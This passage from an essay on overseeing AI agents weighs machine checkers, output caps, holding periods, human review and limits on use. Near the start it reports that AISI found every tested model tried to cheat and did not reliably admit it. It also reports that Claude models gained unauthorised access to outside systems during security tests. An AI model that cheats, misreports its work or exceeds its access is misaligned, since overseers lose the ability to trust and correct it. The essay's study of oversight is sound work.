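Auditors cannot rely on an agent to report its own cheating. AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as using unintended or unauthorised means to reach a goal. Every model tested tried to cheat, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers should not make AI systems more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. A loss of monitorability would then be a reason to hold back a model, even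 if the model is otherwise better.

### Who audits the checker

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of about 141,000 records of security tests. The search found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, but it overlooked a set of relevant records. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for the nonprofit METR.

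The company then scanned about 481 million records. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person working full-time would need about 230 years to read that many records at three minutes each, so a machine had to do it. But preparing for an outside audit had revealed the original gap.

METR has also examined how Anthropic judges the risk from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards were strong. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods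 would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low.

This is weak support for machine checkers, since a risk that is low mainly because models lack capability will probably grow as they improve. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

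METR has since gained more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can still withhold evidence. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

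Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The criticism is fair with regard to power, but the fourth incident suggests that an outsider who can't give orders may still help a company find what it has missed.

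### Slower output

Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that organisations should limit output to what people can check. Law holds people responsible for what AI does, people can check only so much, and competition pushes output beyond that limit. Once this happens, the human check becomes a formality. If reviewers miss errors, nothing prompts the organisation to slow down until a serious failure exposes many of them at once. Naito's rule is

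permitted output = the smaller of what AI can produce and what people can check

In practice this would mean a hard daily cap on cases, a ban on batch approval, and compulsory rotation between task types so that reviewers don't get used to the AI's patterns. Naito applies the argument only to work in which errors have very serious consequences and no mechanical test can show whether an answer is right.

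Naito gives the example of a drug regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them, or one harmful drug. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year. Patent examiners may already have seen such a surge. Japan's patent office received about 82,000 filings in December 2025, 2.7 times as many as the month before. Naito attributes the increase to cheap AI drafting.

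The drug example depends on volume growing faster than accuracy. If the error rate fell a thousandfold instead of tenfold, the regulator would approve one harmful drug in ten years. Naito replies that the error rate can never reach zero, citing a proof that language models can't learn every computable function. That proof doesn't set a minimum error rate for drug reviews or invoices, so it can't show that errors must eventually multiply.

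Naito also rejects machine checkers, because people would have to verify the checkers' output too. But people can verify a checker with samples and planted errors, which takes far less time than repeating all its work. Slower output is therefore not the only way to limit losses.

A cap would reduce the number of faults in the running example. If the agents produced only the 600 outputs a day that people can read, six would be faulty, and reviewers who catch 70% of faults would miss fewer than two, compared with about 96 now. The organisation would give up 9,400 outputs a day to avoid 94 faults, so the cap makes sense only if an average fault costs more than 100 times what an output is worth. For a letter that saves €5 of work, the threshold is €500, which is a plausible cost for a wrong prescription but not for most routine letters. The cap should also be somewhat below 600, because queues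 grow steeply when reviewers are busy all the time.

A ban on batch approval would stop a reviewer from accepting 200 invoices with one click, but the reviewer could still approve each one without reading it, as approval fatigue shows. A good rule would let people look at related changes together.

### Holding what can't be undone

A holding period delays an irreversible action without limiting how many actions agents take. If the organisation holds each of its 200 daily changes to bank account numbers for three days, 600 changes will be waiting at any time, but it will still complete 200 a day.

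The delay helps only if something can reveal the fault before the delay ends. A letter that nobody has received can't prompt a complaint, so holding it achieves nothing unless someone checks it. Staff could confirm a new account number by writing to the supplier at the address already on file. If staff find half of the remaining wrong numbers each day, a one-day hold would stop 50% of all wrong numbers, a three-day hold 88%, and a seven-day hold 99%. Each extra day catches fewer errors than the one before, while suppliers wait longer for their money.

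Companies that slow down may lose ground to those that don't. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may arise because the busiest programmers switched first, but a manager who sees the figure will still be reluctant to bring back the pauses. Naito concedes that most organisations try to strengthen supervision instead of limiting output.

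In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would impose a holding period on AI development. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the law would also bind a company's domestic rivals, waiting would put it at less of a disadvantage. But as with a held payment, the wait is useful only if tests can reveal a serious fault in time, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods apply here too.

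### When a human check makes things worse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

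The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, after the fatal accident in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it. If they propose human oversight as a safeguard, they would have to provide evidence that it works, and the public could review and reject their justification. Similarly, the World Economic Forum says individual reviewers should have to demonstrate that they can override the system.

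The obvious reply is that an imperfect check may still be better than none. If the organisation is going to send 10,000 outputs a day anyway, catching four faults is better than catching none. Green's objection is that the check may be the reason the organisation gets permission to send them. Leaving aside the system's benefits, a check reduces expected harm only if

chance of use with the check × (1 − share of harm it prevents) < chance of use without it

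The organisation's reviewers catch about 4% of faults. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its managers would adopt the agents without any human check, and the promise of a check raises that to 95%. Expected harm then goes up. A check that prevented 70% of the harm would reduce expected harm even if it raised the chance of adoption from 31% to 100%. The reply is therefore strongest for systems already in use, and Green's argument for decisions about whether to adopt one.

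An organisation can gather the evidence that Green asks for, but doing so takes a lot of reviewing time. To measure detection at a realistic fault rate of 1%, it could plant 100 errors among 10,000 test outputs, which the five reviewers would need nearly 17 working days to check. They would have to find about 79 of the 100 errors to show with reasonable confidence that their true detection rate is above 70%. The organisation would also need to repeat the test, because a test before launch can't measure how well people will detect errors after months of mostly correct output.

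Limits can apply to specific actions rather than whole fields. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets or private code outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Naito expects much broader limits that would keep AI from acting alone in areas such as nuclear reactor design and life-or-death medical decisions.

Limiting the use of agents reduces faults only if the alternative produces fewer. The organisation's 1,000 unusual outputs a day contain 55 faults. Having clerks do this work by hand would prevent 25 faults a day if they made mistakes in 3% of cases, but would add 25 if they made mistakes in 8%.

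### What each answer needs to be true

| Answer | What has to be true | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Machine checkers | They catch faults that agents and people miss, and someone notices when they stop working | Shared blind spots, and agents that are becoming harder to monitor |
| Caps on output | Reviewers catch most faults when they have time to read everything | Rare faults are easy to miss even without time pressure |
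| Holding periods | Something reveals the fault before the hold ends | Many faults become visible only through their effects |
| Limits on use | People can recognise the riskiest uses in advance, and the alternative is safer | Human work has faults too, and nobody can foresee every risk |

An organisation that combines these measures can rely less on each one. Suppose it bars its agents from changing bank account numbers, holds large payments until the recipient's details are confirmed, and lets a machine check the rest. The machine will still miss faults, but a larger share of those will be wrong discounts and badly worded letters, which staff can correct afterwards. People would handle the 200 daily account changes themselves, and reviewers could spend their time on the large payments and a random sample of what the machine had passed.
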